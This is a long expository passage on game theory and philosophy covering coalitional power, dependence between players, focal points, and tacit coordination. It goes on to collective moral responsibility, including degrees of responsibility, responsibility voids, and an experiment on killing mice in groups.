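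Gradwohl and colleagues distinguish a player's influence from the player's *effect*, which is how much the player's vote changes the chance of a yes when the player doesn't know how the others voted. In the majority vote, a motion passes 54% of the time if a given voter says yes and 46% if that voter says no, so the effect is 0.08, the same as the influence. Under parity, every player has an influence of 1 and an effect of 0.

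As in the coin game, a player who sees all 100 other votes decides the parity, but 100 players who cannot see the last player's fair coin have no influence on the odds. This depends on the coin being fair. If it came up yes 60% of the time, the 100 could get whichever parity they wanted 60% of the time.

Most questions about a vote fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the ten voters do not care whether the motion passes but want the closest possible result, 51 to 50 in either direction. Under random voting, this happens about 16% of the time. If the ten cannot see the other votes, their best strategy is to split five and five, which raises the chance to 17%. If they can see the other votes, they succeed whenever the other 91 voters cast between 40 and 51 yes votes, which happens about 79% of the time. They must also agree on who votes yes and who votes no, which ten voters who only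 want the motion to pass do not need to do.

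## Depending on others, and what a coalition needs in order to act together

A coalition can force an outcome if its members have a joint action that guarantees it. The members may still not want that outcome, or may not know which part of the joint action each must play. Both problems concern how players depend on one another, and writers on games use *dependence* for three different relations.

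Wang calls players strategically dependent when they cannot control the outcome alone but can do so by coordinating. In Matching Pennies, each player needs the other player in particular, while a voter in a three-person majority vote needs the support of either one of the other two voters.

Even a dummy player can be unable to secure an outcome alone but able to secure it with others, so this is a weak condition. Luxembourg could not pass a proposal alone but could pass one together with the five other states, which did not need its vote. Dependence for control can therefore be one-sided, as Luxembourg's dependence on the large states was.

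### Contributions that change with the company

A different relation concerns how much players add to a coalition. Igarashi, Izsak and Elkind (2018), in *Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree*, take it from earlier work by Feige and Izsak. Player i depends on player j if, for some coalition S that contains neither of them, i adds a different amount to S when j is present:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ≠ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

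Moving v(S ∪ {j}) to the right and v(S ∪ {i}) to the left shows that this inequality also means that j adds a different amount when i is present. This kind of dependence is therefore always mutual, so it can be drawn as a graph with a line between any two players who depend on each other.

In the shareholders' game [51; 50, 49, 1], B adds 1 to the coalition {A} but nothing to {A, C}, where C has already supplied the missing vote. B and C therefore depend on each other as substitutes, although neither ever needs the other. A and B are complements, because B adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to {A}. Igarashi and colleagues call dependence *positive* when one player's presence can raise what the other adds. They prove that two players in a simple game depend positively on each other exactly when some minimal winning coalition contains both. In the EEC Council under the 12-vote rule,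 the five states other than Luxembourg all depend positively on one another, while Luxembourg has no positive dependence with any state because it belongs to no minimal winning coalition.

They also prove that a player i is a dummy exactly when v({i}) = 0 and i depends on nobody. They need the condition v({i}) = 0 because by "dummy" they mean a null player. Dropping it gives the strict dummies, which are the isolated points of the graph. If nobody's presence changes what i adds, then i adds the same amount to every coalition as to the empty one, v({i}). The street musician who earns 20 euros with or without a band is isolated, and so is a dictator, who adds 1 to every coalition of the other players.

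According to the same theorem, it is enough to check for positive dependence. This is correct for votes but fails in games where a new member can reduce what a coalition earns. Suppose a singer earns 1 alone, a heckler earns nothing alone, and the two earn nothing together. The singer's presence never increases what the heckler adds, so the heckler has no positive dependence. But the heckler is not null, because joining the singer reduces the total from 1 to 0.

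The graph can save much computation. If i depends on only d other players, then what i adds to a coalition depends only on which of those d are in it, so there are at most 2^d amounts to find. For a player who depends on 5 others in a game of 50, there are at most 32. Igarashi and colleagues use this to compute Shapley values quickly when d is small. Constructing the graph is hard in general, as one would expect, since it shows which players in a vote are dummies.

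### Needing a favour

Neither of these relations takes account of what the players want. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli did so in 1992, in a theory of social interaction. On their definition, x depends on y when x has a goal that x cannot achieve and y can. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (2010), turned this into a definition for games, which they describe as the need for a favour. In a given action profile, player i depends on player j if

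no other action by j would give i a better outcome, as long as everyone else's action stays the same.

In other words, j is playing a best response, judged by i's preferences. i and j can be the same person. A player who depends on themselves is playing a best response by their own preferences, so a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player depends on themselves.

The table applies the definition to three games. In Matching Pennies, the first player wants a match and the second a mismatch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Grossi and Turrini give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

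| Game and outcome | First player depends on | Second player depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies, match | both players | nobody |
| Matching Pennies, mismatch | nobody | both players |
| Both want a match, match | both players | both players |
| Both want a match, mismatch | nobody | nobody |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | the second player | the first player |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, only the first defects | both players | nobody |
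| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | themselves | themselves |

In Matching Pennies, the winner depends on the loser's choice of heads or tails, but the loser gains nothing from the winner's choice. Every outcome has a winner and a loser, so dependence is never mutual. The two players together could settle whether the coins match, but neither has a reason to join that coalition, because either result would cost one of them a penny.

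If both players want a match, each depends on the other at each of the two matches. Only the preferences have changed, and the coins, the actions and every coalition's powers are the same as before.

Suppose we take a two-player game, delete every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, and repeat this until there is nothing left to delete. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) proves that if this does not solve the game, every surviving strategy belongs to a two-by-two game within it that is a weak form of one of the two coin games, either Matching Pennies or the game in which both players want a match.

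The definition has the awkward consequence that players can depend on someone whose action makes no difference. In the committee [10; 7, 6, 2], the third member is a dummy, so both of their possible votes are equally good for everyone and each is a best response for everyone. The first two members therefore "depend" on the third in every profile. One can avoid this by also requiring that some other action by j would have been worse for i. The table stays the same under this stricter definition, because in these games every change of action makes a difference to both players.

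### Swapping strategies

With more than two players, favours can form a cycle in which Ann helps Bob, Bob helps Carol and Carol helps Ann. Grossi and Turrini call an outcome *reciprocal* if the players divide into groups that each form such a cycle, counting a player who depends on themselves as a cycle of one.

They prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when it would be an equilibrium after some exchange of strategies, in which the players keep their own preferences but choose each other's actions. They illustrate this with a story by Rohit Parikh. A passer-by asks two horsemen to race and offers 100 dollars to the owner of the slower horse. Each rides as slowly as possible, and soon neither is moving. A second passer-by advises them to switch horses. Each then rides the other's horse as fast as he can, because he wants his own horse to lose.

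The same exchange resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prisoner who chose the other's action would always choose cooperation, because it raises their own payoff from 1 to 3 or from 0 to 2. Joint cooperation is therefore reciprocal. An exchange doesn't help in Matching Pennies, because if each player decides which face the other's coin shows, the game is still Matching Pennies and has no stable pair of choices.

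Reciprocity can also hold for only some of the players. Grossi and Turrini describe three jurors who all want a guilty verdict but would each rather have the other two say guilty. If all three say guilty, each gets 3. If one says innocent while the others say guilty, that juror gets 4 and the others get 2 each. If all say innocent, each gets 1.

Suppose jurors 2 and 3 say guilty and juror 1 does not. Jurors 2 and 3 depend on each other, since either one's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if the other switched. Juror 1 benefits from both but helps neither. The pair still has a motive to act, because by promising each other to say guilty, they secure at least 2 each whatever juror 1 does, compared with 1 each if nobody says guilty.

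In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, Grossi and Turrini build this idea into the powers of coalitions. An *agreement* is a reciprocal outcome together with an exchange of strategies that would make it an equilibrium. In a *dependence game*, coalitions can act only through agreements. Two prisoners acting together could ordinarily force any of the four outcomes, but in the dependence game they cannot force the one in which the first defects and the second cooperates, because the second gets nothing in return. The two players in ordinary Matching Pennies together have full control over whether the coins match, but no agreement is open to them, so they can force nothing in the dependence game.

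Grossi and Turrini mostly work with a stricter form of dependence, in which j's action has to be the best for i whatever the others do. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. But when two people both want a match, showing heads helps only a partner who also shows heads, so neither heads nor tails meets it, and the two can form no coalition in the dependence game. None of the four outcomes counts as unstable, not even the mismatches that both players dislike, which is strange for two people with exactly the same goal. Grossi and Turrini point out that one can also define agreements with the weaker form of dependence, under which the two players depend on each other at both matches.

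### Paying for cooperation and making it bind

So the game form determines what a coalition's members can guarantee, but whether they have any reason to do it depends on their preferences. Payments can sometimes give them a reason if they lack one.

In the usual version of Matching Pennies, player 1 cannot profit by paying player 2 to cooperate in a match. Player 2 loses a penny to player 1 on a match, so player 1 would have to hand back at least that penny.

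Now suppose a match is worth 5 euros to player 1 and nothing to player 2, while a mismatch is worth 1 euro to player 2 and nothing to player 1. If each tosses a coin, player 1 averages 2.50 euros and player 2 averages 0.50, and neither can guarantee a higher average alone. If they agree on a match instead, player 1 receives 5 euros, and both are better off if player 1 pays player 2 more than 0.50 but less than 2.50. These payments, together with the two end points, make up the core of the game, because neither player could do better alone. Bikakis and Caire (2020), in *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation*, state the general requirement that a coalition must offer its members enough to motivate them to collaborate.

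A payment of 0.60 euros is enough only if the agreement binds player 2 to show the right face, because player 2 can otherwise collect a full euro by showing the other one. If player 2 remains free to choose and player 1 promises to pay only if the coins match, the payment has to exceed 1 euro. Player 2 then also wants a match, and the game becomes one of mutual dependence. The players now need to enforce only player 1's promise to pay, but they do still need to enforce it, since player 1 would rather keep the money once the coins have been shown.

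In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, but they lack a reason to carry it out. As the table shows, at joint cooperation each player depends on the other and not on themselves, so each gives up 1 to benefit the other. Suppose each makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.50 for cooperating. Cooperating then costs 1 and earns 1.50, so both do it, the two payments cancel, and each ends up with 2. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017), remarks that the prisoners would probably not cooperate if they could only talk to each other. They would also need to commit to a common goal.

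The difficulty for two people who both want their coins to match is settling on the same side. They need no contract, because once they have settled on heads, each loses by choosing tails.

### Two ways to match

The claim that two players together can force a match means only that some pair of actions produces one. Two pairs do, both players choosing heads or both choosing tails. If the players cannot communicate, one may choose heads and the other tails, and they will fail to match.

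In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking 42 people to name heads or tails. Each knew that they and an unseen partner would win a prize if they named the same one, and 36 said heads. Schelling called such a conspicuous choice a *focal point*. Players can expect each other to notice it, even though the rules of the game don't favour it.

If a share h of a population picks heads, two people drawn at random match with probability

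h² + (1 − h)² = 1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)².

The right-hand side shows that the chance of a match is never below 1/2 and rises with any shared leaning towards heads or tails. With 36 out of 42, h is about 0.86 and the chance of a match is about 76%. Someone who knew about this leaning and always said heads would match 86% of the time.

Schelling's respondents were not a scientific sample, and they might simply have liked saying heads. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by asking one group just to pick an answer and rewarding another group for matching an unknown partner. In the first group 76% chose heads, and in the second 87% did. By the formula, two people from the first group would match about 64% of the time and two from the second about 77%. For the coin, then, most of the agreement comes from existing habit, and trying to coordinate adds to it. The difference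 is clearer for other questions. Asked for a number, people who were just picking most often wrote 7, while those trying to match most often wrote 1.

A shared leaning does not help two people who want their coins to differ. If each shows heads with probability h, their chance of a mismatch is 2h(1 − h), which never exceeds 1/2 and falls as the leaning grows. To do better, they need something that tells them apart, such as a rule that the older one shows heads. The pair has the same power over a mismatch as over a match, but a mismatch is harder to arrange without communication.

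A 77% chance is far from a guarantee. Hawke asks when two players can be certain of reaching a goal without communicating, and leaves out focal points by assuming that players cannot avoid the problem by reframing it.

### Ability without communication

Hawke starts from the claim that Coalition Logic takes communication for granted. Its formulas express only that a suitable joint action exists, and the players can rely on this only if they can tell each other which action to use. Following the economist John Harsanyi, Hawke calls a game *vocal* if the players can communicate at will and *tacit* if they cannot, and adds an operator for what a pair can achieve in a tacit game.

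An action is useless for a goal if it fails whatever the other player does, and a player who shares the goal will never choose a useless action. By Hawke's definition, two players can secure a goal tacitly if they could secure it by talking and one of them has an action that succeeds with every action of the other that is not useless. The table applies this definition to two coins.

| Shared goal | With communication | Without |
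|---|---|---|
| Both coins show heads | yes | yes |
| At least one coin shows heads | yes | yes |
| The coins match | yes | no |
| The coins differ | yes | no |

If two players want both their coins to show heads, showing tails guarantees failure, so each can count on the other to show heads. If they want at least one head, either can guarantee success by showing heads. If they want the coins to match, either face can succeed or fail, depending on what the other player shows.

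Some familiar laws of coalitional power fail when players must coordinate tacitly. One is that a coalition that can force an event can also force any less demanding event. Two players who each choose heads or tails can tacitly secure two heads, but they cannot tacitly secure a match, even though two heads are a match. Two tails are also a match, so players who only need to match don't know which of the two to aim for.

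Players also cannot always combine their separate guarantees, although superadditivity suggests that they can. Player 1 can rule out the profile in which player 1 shows heads and player 2 tails, by showing tails. Player 2 can rule out the opposite profile, also by showing tails. If both do this, the coins match. But player 1 could instead rule out the opposite profile by showing heads, and player 2 would then have to show heads to rule out the first. Each player can rule out either mismatch, but without talking they cannot agree on who will rule out which.

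A vote on a single motion avoids this problem, because members who want it to pass can all vote yes. They would need to talk if there were several versions of the motion and they had to concentrate their votes on one.

Even where no message is necessary, Hawke's definition requires the players to know the possible actions and their results, the current state of the game, and that they are on the same side. Each must also be able to count on the other to take a sure route to the goal if there is one and never to choose a useless action. All of this must be *common knowledge*, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Hawke's logic covers only two players, and Hawke gives a counterexample to the obvious extension to three.

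### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), let players reason in more steps and start from private beliefs, which may be incomplete or false. Each player drops a strategy if they believe another one succeeds in every case where the first does, and in some cases where the first fails. Players repeat this comparison, given what they believe the others have dropped, until no more strategies are dropped. The group is jointly able to reach the goal if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds.

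A small game shows what the extra steps can achieve. Two people each write down 1, 2 or 3, and they succeed if the numbers differ by one or if both are 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | success | success | failure |
| **2** | success | failure | success |
| **3** | failure | success | failure |

The players have no tacit ability by Hawke's definition, because no number is useless and none is sure to work. But 3 succeeds only against 2, and 1 succeeds against both 1 and 2, so both players drop 3. Of the remaining numbers, 2 succeeds only against 1, while 1 succeeds against both, so both players write 1. A player needs to know only the rules and the goal to drop 3. Dropping 2 also requires believing that the other player has dropped 3, which depends on beliefs about what the other knows and wants.

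Further rounds of elimination do not help two people who want their coins to match. Heads and tails each succeed if the other person chooses the same side, so no round eliminates either choice. To coordinate, the players need something from outside the game, such as a message, a convention or a focal point.

Players may also need to know something about the world. In the examples of Ghaderi and colleagues, P acts first, and Q acts after seeing what P does. Suppose each can press a button or leave it alone, and only P can see whether a lamp is on.

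In one version, exactly one of P and Q must press, P if the lamp is on and Q if it is off. P knows what to do, and Q succeeds by doing the opposite of P, as long as Q knows that P can see the lamp. P's action then works as a signal, though nobody agreed on one beforehand.

A second version drops the requirement on P. Q must still leave the button alone if the lamp is on and press it if the lamp is off. Every way of succeeding in the first version also succeeds here, but the two players are no longer jointly able to reach the goal. P could press to indicate either that the lamp is on or that it is off, and Q cannot tell which.

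Relaxing the goal further can restore the ability. Suppose that, when the lamp is off, the goal is also met if neither of them presses. P can then guarantee success with the lamp off by not pressing. If P presses, Q can infer that the lamp is on and leave the button alone. If P does not press, Q can also leave the button alone, because that works whether the lamp is on or off.

Q's beliefs about P must also be right in detail. In the first version, Q may correctly believe that P knows the state of the lamp but be wrong about what P sees. Ghaderi and colleagues show that this true belief is not enough for joint ability, because Q may have planned for the wrong action.

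*Epistemic JAADL* (Liu, Liang and Liu, 2023) adapts this approach to a logic whose statements a computer can check, and applies it to two robots that can each push a carriage or wait. The carriage can be at position 0, 1 or 2. It moves if exactly one robot pushes and stays put if both push or both wait. To get it from position 0 to position 1, the first robot must push and the second must wait. If both robots know where the carriage is, each has only one action that can succeed, so they don't need to exchange messages.

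Suppose the first robot mistakes position 0 for position 2. From position 2, the carriage reaches position 1 only if the second robot pushes and the first waits. The first robot therefore waits, and the carriage cannot reach position 1 whatever the second robot does. Correct information would solve this problem, but it would not help if the carriage were already at position 1 and had to stay there. The robots would then have to both push or both wait, which is the same coordination problem as choosing between two heads and two tails.

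## Responsibility when nobody could settle the outcome alone

When people do harm together, or fail together to prevent it, others want to know which of them should answer for the result. A common defence is that no single member of the group was in control:

1. A person answers for an outcome only if they could control it.
2. No member of the group could force the outcome or its opposite.
3. Therefore, no member of the group answers for the outcome.

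The first premise is appealing because we do not blame people for earthquakes. The second is that each member has full inability. Wang suggests a version of this argument as a subject for future work. Wang calls a coalition with full inability "strategically irrelevant" to the outcome and proposes that full inability may be enough to excuse the coalition.

Suppose two workers at a chemical plant each set a valve to A or B, out of each other's sight, and waste flows into a river if the settings match. This is a game of Matching Pennies, so each worker has full inability. Suppose also that they have agreed to pollute the river, and both choose A. The argument excuses them both, although each knew what the other would do and could have kept the river clean by choosing B.

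Each worker is always pivotal, so full inability is not the same as irrelevance. If there are nine valves and a leak occurs whenever an even number are set to A, Wang's condition would excuse even eight conspirators as a group, because the ninth worker could still upset their plan.

"Control" can mean two things here. If it means being able to guarantee a result, the second premise is true of the two workers, but their conspiracy is a counterexample to the first. If it means being able to change the result given what the others do, the first premise is more plausible, but the second is false, because either worker could have prevented the leak.

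In some votes, the second premise is true even in this weaker sense. In an 11–0 vote, no voter could have changed the result by switching sides. But if that cleared them all of responsibility, six people would answer for a wrong that passed 6–5 and nobody would answer for one that passed 11–0. Wrongdoers could then clear themselves by winning over more supporters.

### Whether a dummy has a better excuse

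Suppose the committee [10; 7, 6, 2] votes unanimously to evict a family. The third member's vote made no difference this time, and could not have made one however the others voted. This seems a good excuse as far as the eviction is concerned.

It does not excuse the vote itself, which the third member fully controlled. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. We hold people *accountable* when we praise, blame or punish them for what their actions brought about. We *attribute* an action to them when we treat them as its author and judge the values it expresses. The third member is not accountable for the eviction, but if they voted for it, we can still attribute that vote to them and think less of them.

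The excuse also applies only to the vote as modelled. If the committee cannot meet without all three members, the third could have stopped the eviction by staying at home, and so is not a dummy in the larger game that includes the decision to attend. Braham and van Hees similarly argue that a member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it, because the vote might not have happened if that member had not joined the committee.

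Outside voting, being a dummy may not excuse someone. If the second worker at the plant can see the first worker's valve, the first is a dummy with respect to the leak, like the player who shows a coin first. But suppose the second worker never looks and always chooses A. If the first worker knows this and also chooses A, the first worker has polluted the river. So the committee member is excused only because they could never be pivotal.

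### Degrees of responsibility

One way to deal with the 11–0 vote is to let responsibility come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition of cause that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, a vote is a cause of the result if the result would depend on it after some change in the other votes. If k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change, the voter's *degree of responsibility* is

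1/(1 + k).

If a vote is not a cause of the result, its degree of responsibility is 0. With 11 voters and majority rule, each voter on the winning side has the following degree.

| Result | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. Each of the six winners of a 6–5 vote, for example, has a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter a degree of 1/501 after a vote of 1001–0 and warns that the degree does not behave like a probability.

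A dummy in a vote has a degree of 0, because no change in the other votes would make the result depend on the dummy's vote. The two workers who both chose A each have a degree of 1. The measure therefore tracks how close a person came to being pivotal, and being completely unable to settle the outcome alone does not lower it.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

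Two workers who did the same thing can have different degrees of blame if their beliefs differed. A worker who thought the other equally likely to choose A or B has a degree of blame of 1/2 for the leak, whichever setting they chose. A worker who was 90% sure that the other would choose A, and chose A as well, has a degree of blame of 0.9. A dummy can also be to blame. Suppose the third committee member expected both colleagues to vote for the eviction and wrongly believed that the quota was 8, which would let any two members pass it. The member would then have expected to become pivotal if one colleague switched, so their degree of blame is 1/2 even though their degree of responsibility is 0.

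The most serious objection to this measure is that it dilutes responsibility as more people join in. Adding five unneeded accomplices lowers a wrongdoer's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/6, and also lowers the wrongdoer's blame if he expected their help. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often takes the opposite approach. If two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from either of them.

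The measure can also stay the same when people feel that responsibility is diluted. The winner's only supporter in a 1–0 vote and each of the 100 supporters in a 100–99 vote have a degree of 1. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people a degree of 1/2 and suggest weighting it by the size of the load. By their own definition, however, each has a degree of 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been absent. The weighted formula also gives both a 1.

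Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They deliberately left out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

### Contributing when one could have avoided it

On Braham and van Hees's account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their action contributed causally to it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

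They use a test from legal theory, under which an action contributed causally to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual actions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three people lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. All three contributed, because each belongs to a pair that was sufficient, and one person alone would not have been. Each voter in an 11–0 vote also contributed, because each belongs to a group of six whose votes were just enough. A dummy's vote never contributes, because any set of votes that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

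A person may be able to avoid contributing to an outcome without being able to prevent it. In another of Braham and van Hees's examples, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. The second sniper was certain to shoot, so the first could not have saved the victim. The first is still responsible, because the first could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire. Braham and van Hees present this as a challenge to the claim that moral responsibility requires control of the outcome, the first premise of the argument from lack of control.

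More precisely, they compare actions by their *avoidance potential*. This is the number of combinations of other people's actions, among those the person could reasonably expect, in which the action would not contribute to the outcome. A person who contributed is responsible if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. A driver who gives up a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it, because refusing was not a reasonable alternative.

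This account holds all eleven voters responsible after an 11–0 vote, so nobody is excused because more people voted for the outcome than were needed. But its test for causes is very permissive. Braham and van Hees accept that people who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election contributed causally to George W. Bush's victory.

For example, suppose Bush gets 4 votes, Gore 3 and Ralph Nader 2. Bush's 4 votes, 2 of Gore's and Nader's 2 are together sufficient for Bush to win, because the one remaining vote can bring a rival to at most 3. If we take one of those Gore votes out of the set, two votes are open, and both could go to Nader, who would then tie with Bush. That Gore vote is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set.

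Braham and van Hees answer that Gore's voters were still not responsible, because voting for Gore gave them the best chance of not contributing to a Bush victory. Nader's voters had a better option and did not take it. This acquits the right people, but almost entirely because of the third condition, which makes the verdict depend on what voters expected each other to do and on which alternatives were reasonable. People who disagree about blame are likely to disagree about those too.

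### Responsibility voids

Sometimes nobody meets all three conditions. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a *responsibility void*. Their example is two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. Each has to choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, the other is equally likely to be at either, and they go to different places. Both contributed to the failure to meet, but neither had an option less likely to contribute to it, so neither is responsible.

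The friends are playing Matching Pennies with a shared goal. As the argument from lack of control concludes, they are not responsible for failing to meet. But they are excused because neither place was the safer choice given their beliefs, not because they lacked control. If each had thought the other 90% likely to go to the station, anyone who went to the café would be responsible for the failure.

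A convention can therefore remove a responsibility void. Someone who says tails despite knowing that most people say heads when they try to match a partner has passed up a safer option. The friends might also be responsible for the void itself, since they could have agreed on a place beforehand. If the game includes their earlier telephone call, each had a good way to avoid the failure.

A responsibility void is more troubling when the players are a team. If two rivals end up with a result that neither wanted, no joint undertaking has failed, so there is no collective responsibility. But if two rescuers are needed at the same entrance of a burning building and go to different ones, their team has failed. If they had no plan and neither could tell which entrance the other would choose, it is hard to say which of them was at fault.

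The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that voids can also arise in committees. In his example, three workers decide whether to give up some of their pay to buy a safety device. They vote by majority on three questions and buy the device only if the answer to all three is yes.

| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Should they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
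| Worker A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worker B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | the rule says yes |

All three workers oppose the purchase, yet their votes commit them to it. Pettit concludes that the workers' families can blame only the group. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided contributing by voting no on every question. So a responsibility void exists only if it is unreasonable to expect people to vote against their honest opinions. That may well be unreasonable for experts voting on facts, but it is less so for people voting on their own interests.

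Braham and van Hees also ask whether better rules could prevent voids. They prove that a procedure with at least three outcomes can rule out both voids and *fragmentation* only if it has a dictator. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee splits three ways between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's casting vote goes to Ben. Only Ben and Alice are theorists. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a theorist. The chair is responsible for both.

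Braham and van Hees would rather accept some fragmentation than voids or a dictator. One could object that the theorem treats every feature of an outcome as morally relevant, however trivial. They reply that the proof does not need all these features, but they leave open which ones it needs.

A responsibility gap can also be partial. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses cases such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which individuals are responsible but, on leading theories, their joint responsibility does not cover all of the harm.

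### What people do when they are unlikely to be pivotal

People who take part in a wrong often say it would have happened without them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether this thought affects behaviour.

In one condition, 124 participants each decided alone about the life of one mouse. They could take 10 euros and have the mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. In the other, 128 participants decided simultaneously in groups of eight. Each again got 10 euros for choosing to kill and nothing for refusing, but if even one member chose to kill, all eight of the group's mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards.)

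The mice were saved only if all eight members refused to kill them. Any member could therefore force the killing, but nobody could prevent it alone, and a member was pivotal only if the other seven refused.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. One such choice was enough to kill all of a group's mice, and all the mice died in all 16 groups.

After choosing, group members estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused. About a quarter put it at 3.5% or less, and another quarter put it above 35%. Those who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were less likely to have chosen to kill.

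Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a person minds the mice's deaths c times as much as they value 10 euros and believes that they are pivotal with probability p. Choosing to kill increases the expected harm by only p × c, so someone who weighs consequences takes the money if

p × c ≤ 1.

Someone who puts p at 10% will therefore take the money even if they mind the deaths ten times as much as they value it. Each person who takes it makes the others less likely to be pivotal, which gives the others more reason to take it too. Falk and colleagues estimate from the model that only 8.9% of participants would have chosen to kill eight mice if each had decided alone. This estimate assumes that how much people mind the deaths is unrelated to their beliefs about being pivotal.

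They found the same pattern when participants could either keep 10 euros or have 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received 120 euros if everyone gave and nothing otherwise. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group produced a donation. In a second round, after the groups learned that their donation had failed, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone.

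Participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. Given how many people gave in the first round, the chance that seven randomly chosen others would all give was about 0.2%. To test whether people who had taken the money later told themselves that it had made no difference, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved observers for the same estimate and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average was close to the participants', so self-serving beliefs probably do not explain much of the effect, although some individuals may have had them. Another possible motive is fairness within the group, since someone who gives may end up with less than members who kept the money.

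In a third version, the members of 30 groups chose one at a time, each knowing what the earlier ones had done. In the first round, once one person had kept the money and destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed kept the money too. They knew that giving up 10 euros could no longer help the charity.

These results show that people act as if a small chance of being pivotal were an excuse, but they don't show that the excuse is valid. The argument from full inability does not apply to the group members who chose to kill, because each could force the killing alone. If four members of a group chose to kill, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/4. On Braham and van Hees's account, all four are responsible if giving up 10 euros was a reasonable alternative, because each choice was sufficient for the killing and each member could have avoided contributing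 by refusing.

Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding the energy company Enron's losses, once said that if he had refused, the company would have found another chief financial officer, but that this "doesn't excuse it". Some participants apparently agreed. Of the group members who were certain that they were not pivotal, and so believed that refusing would not save any mice, 17.9% still refused to kill.
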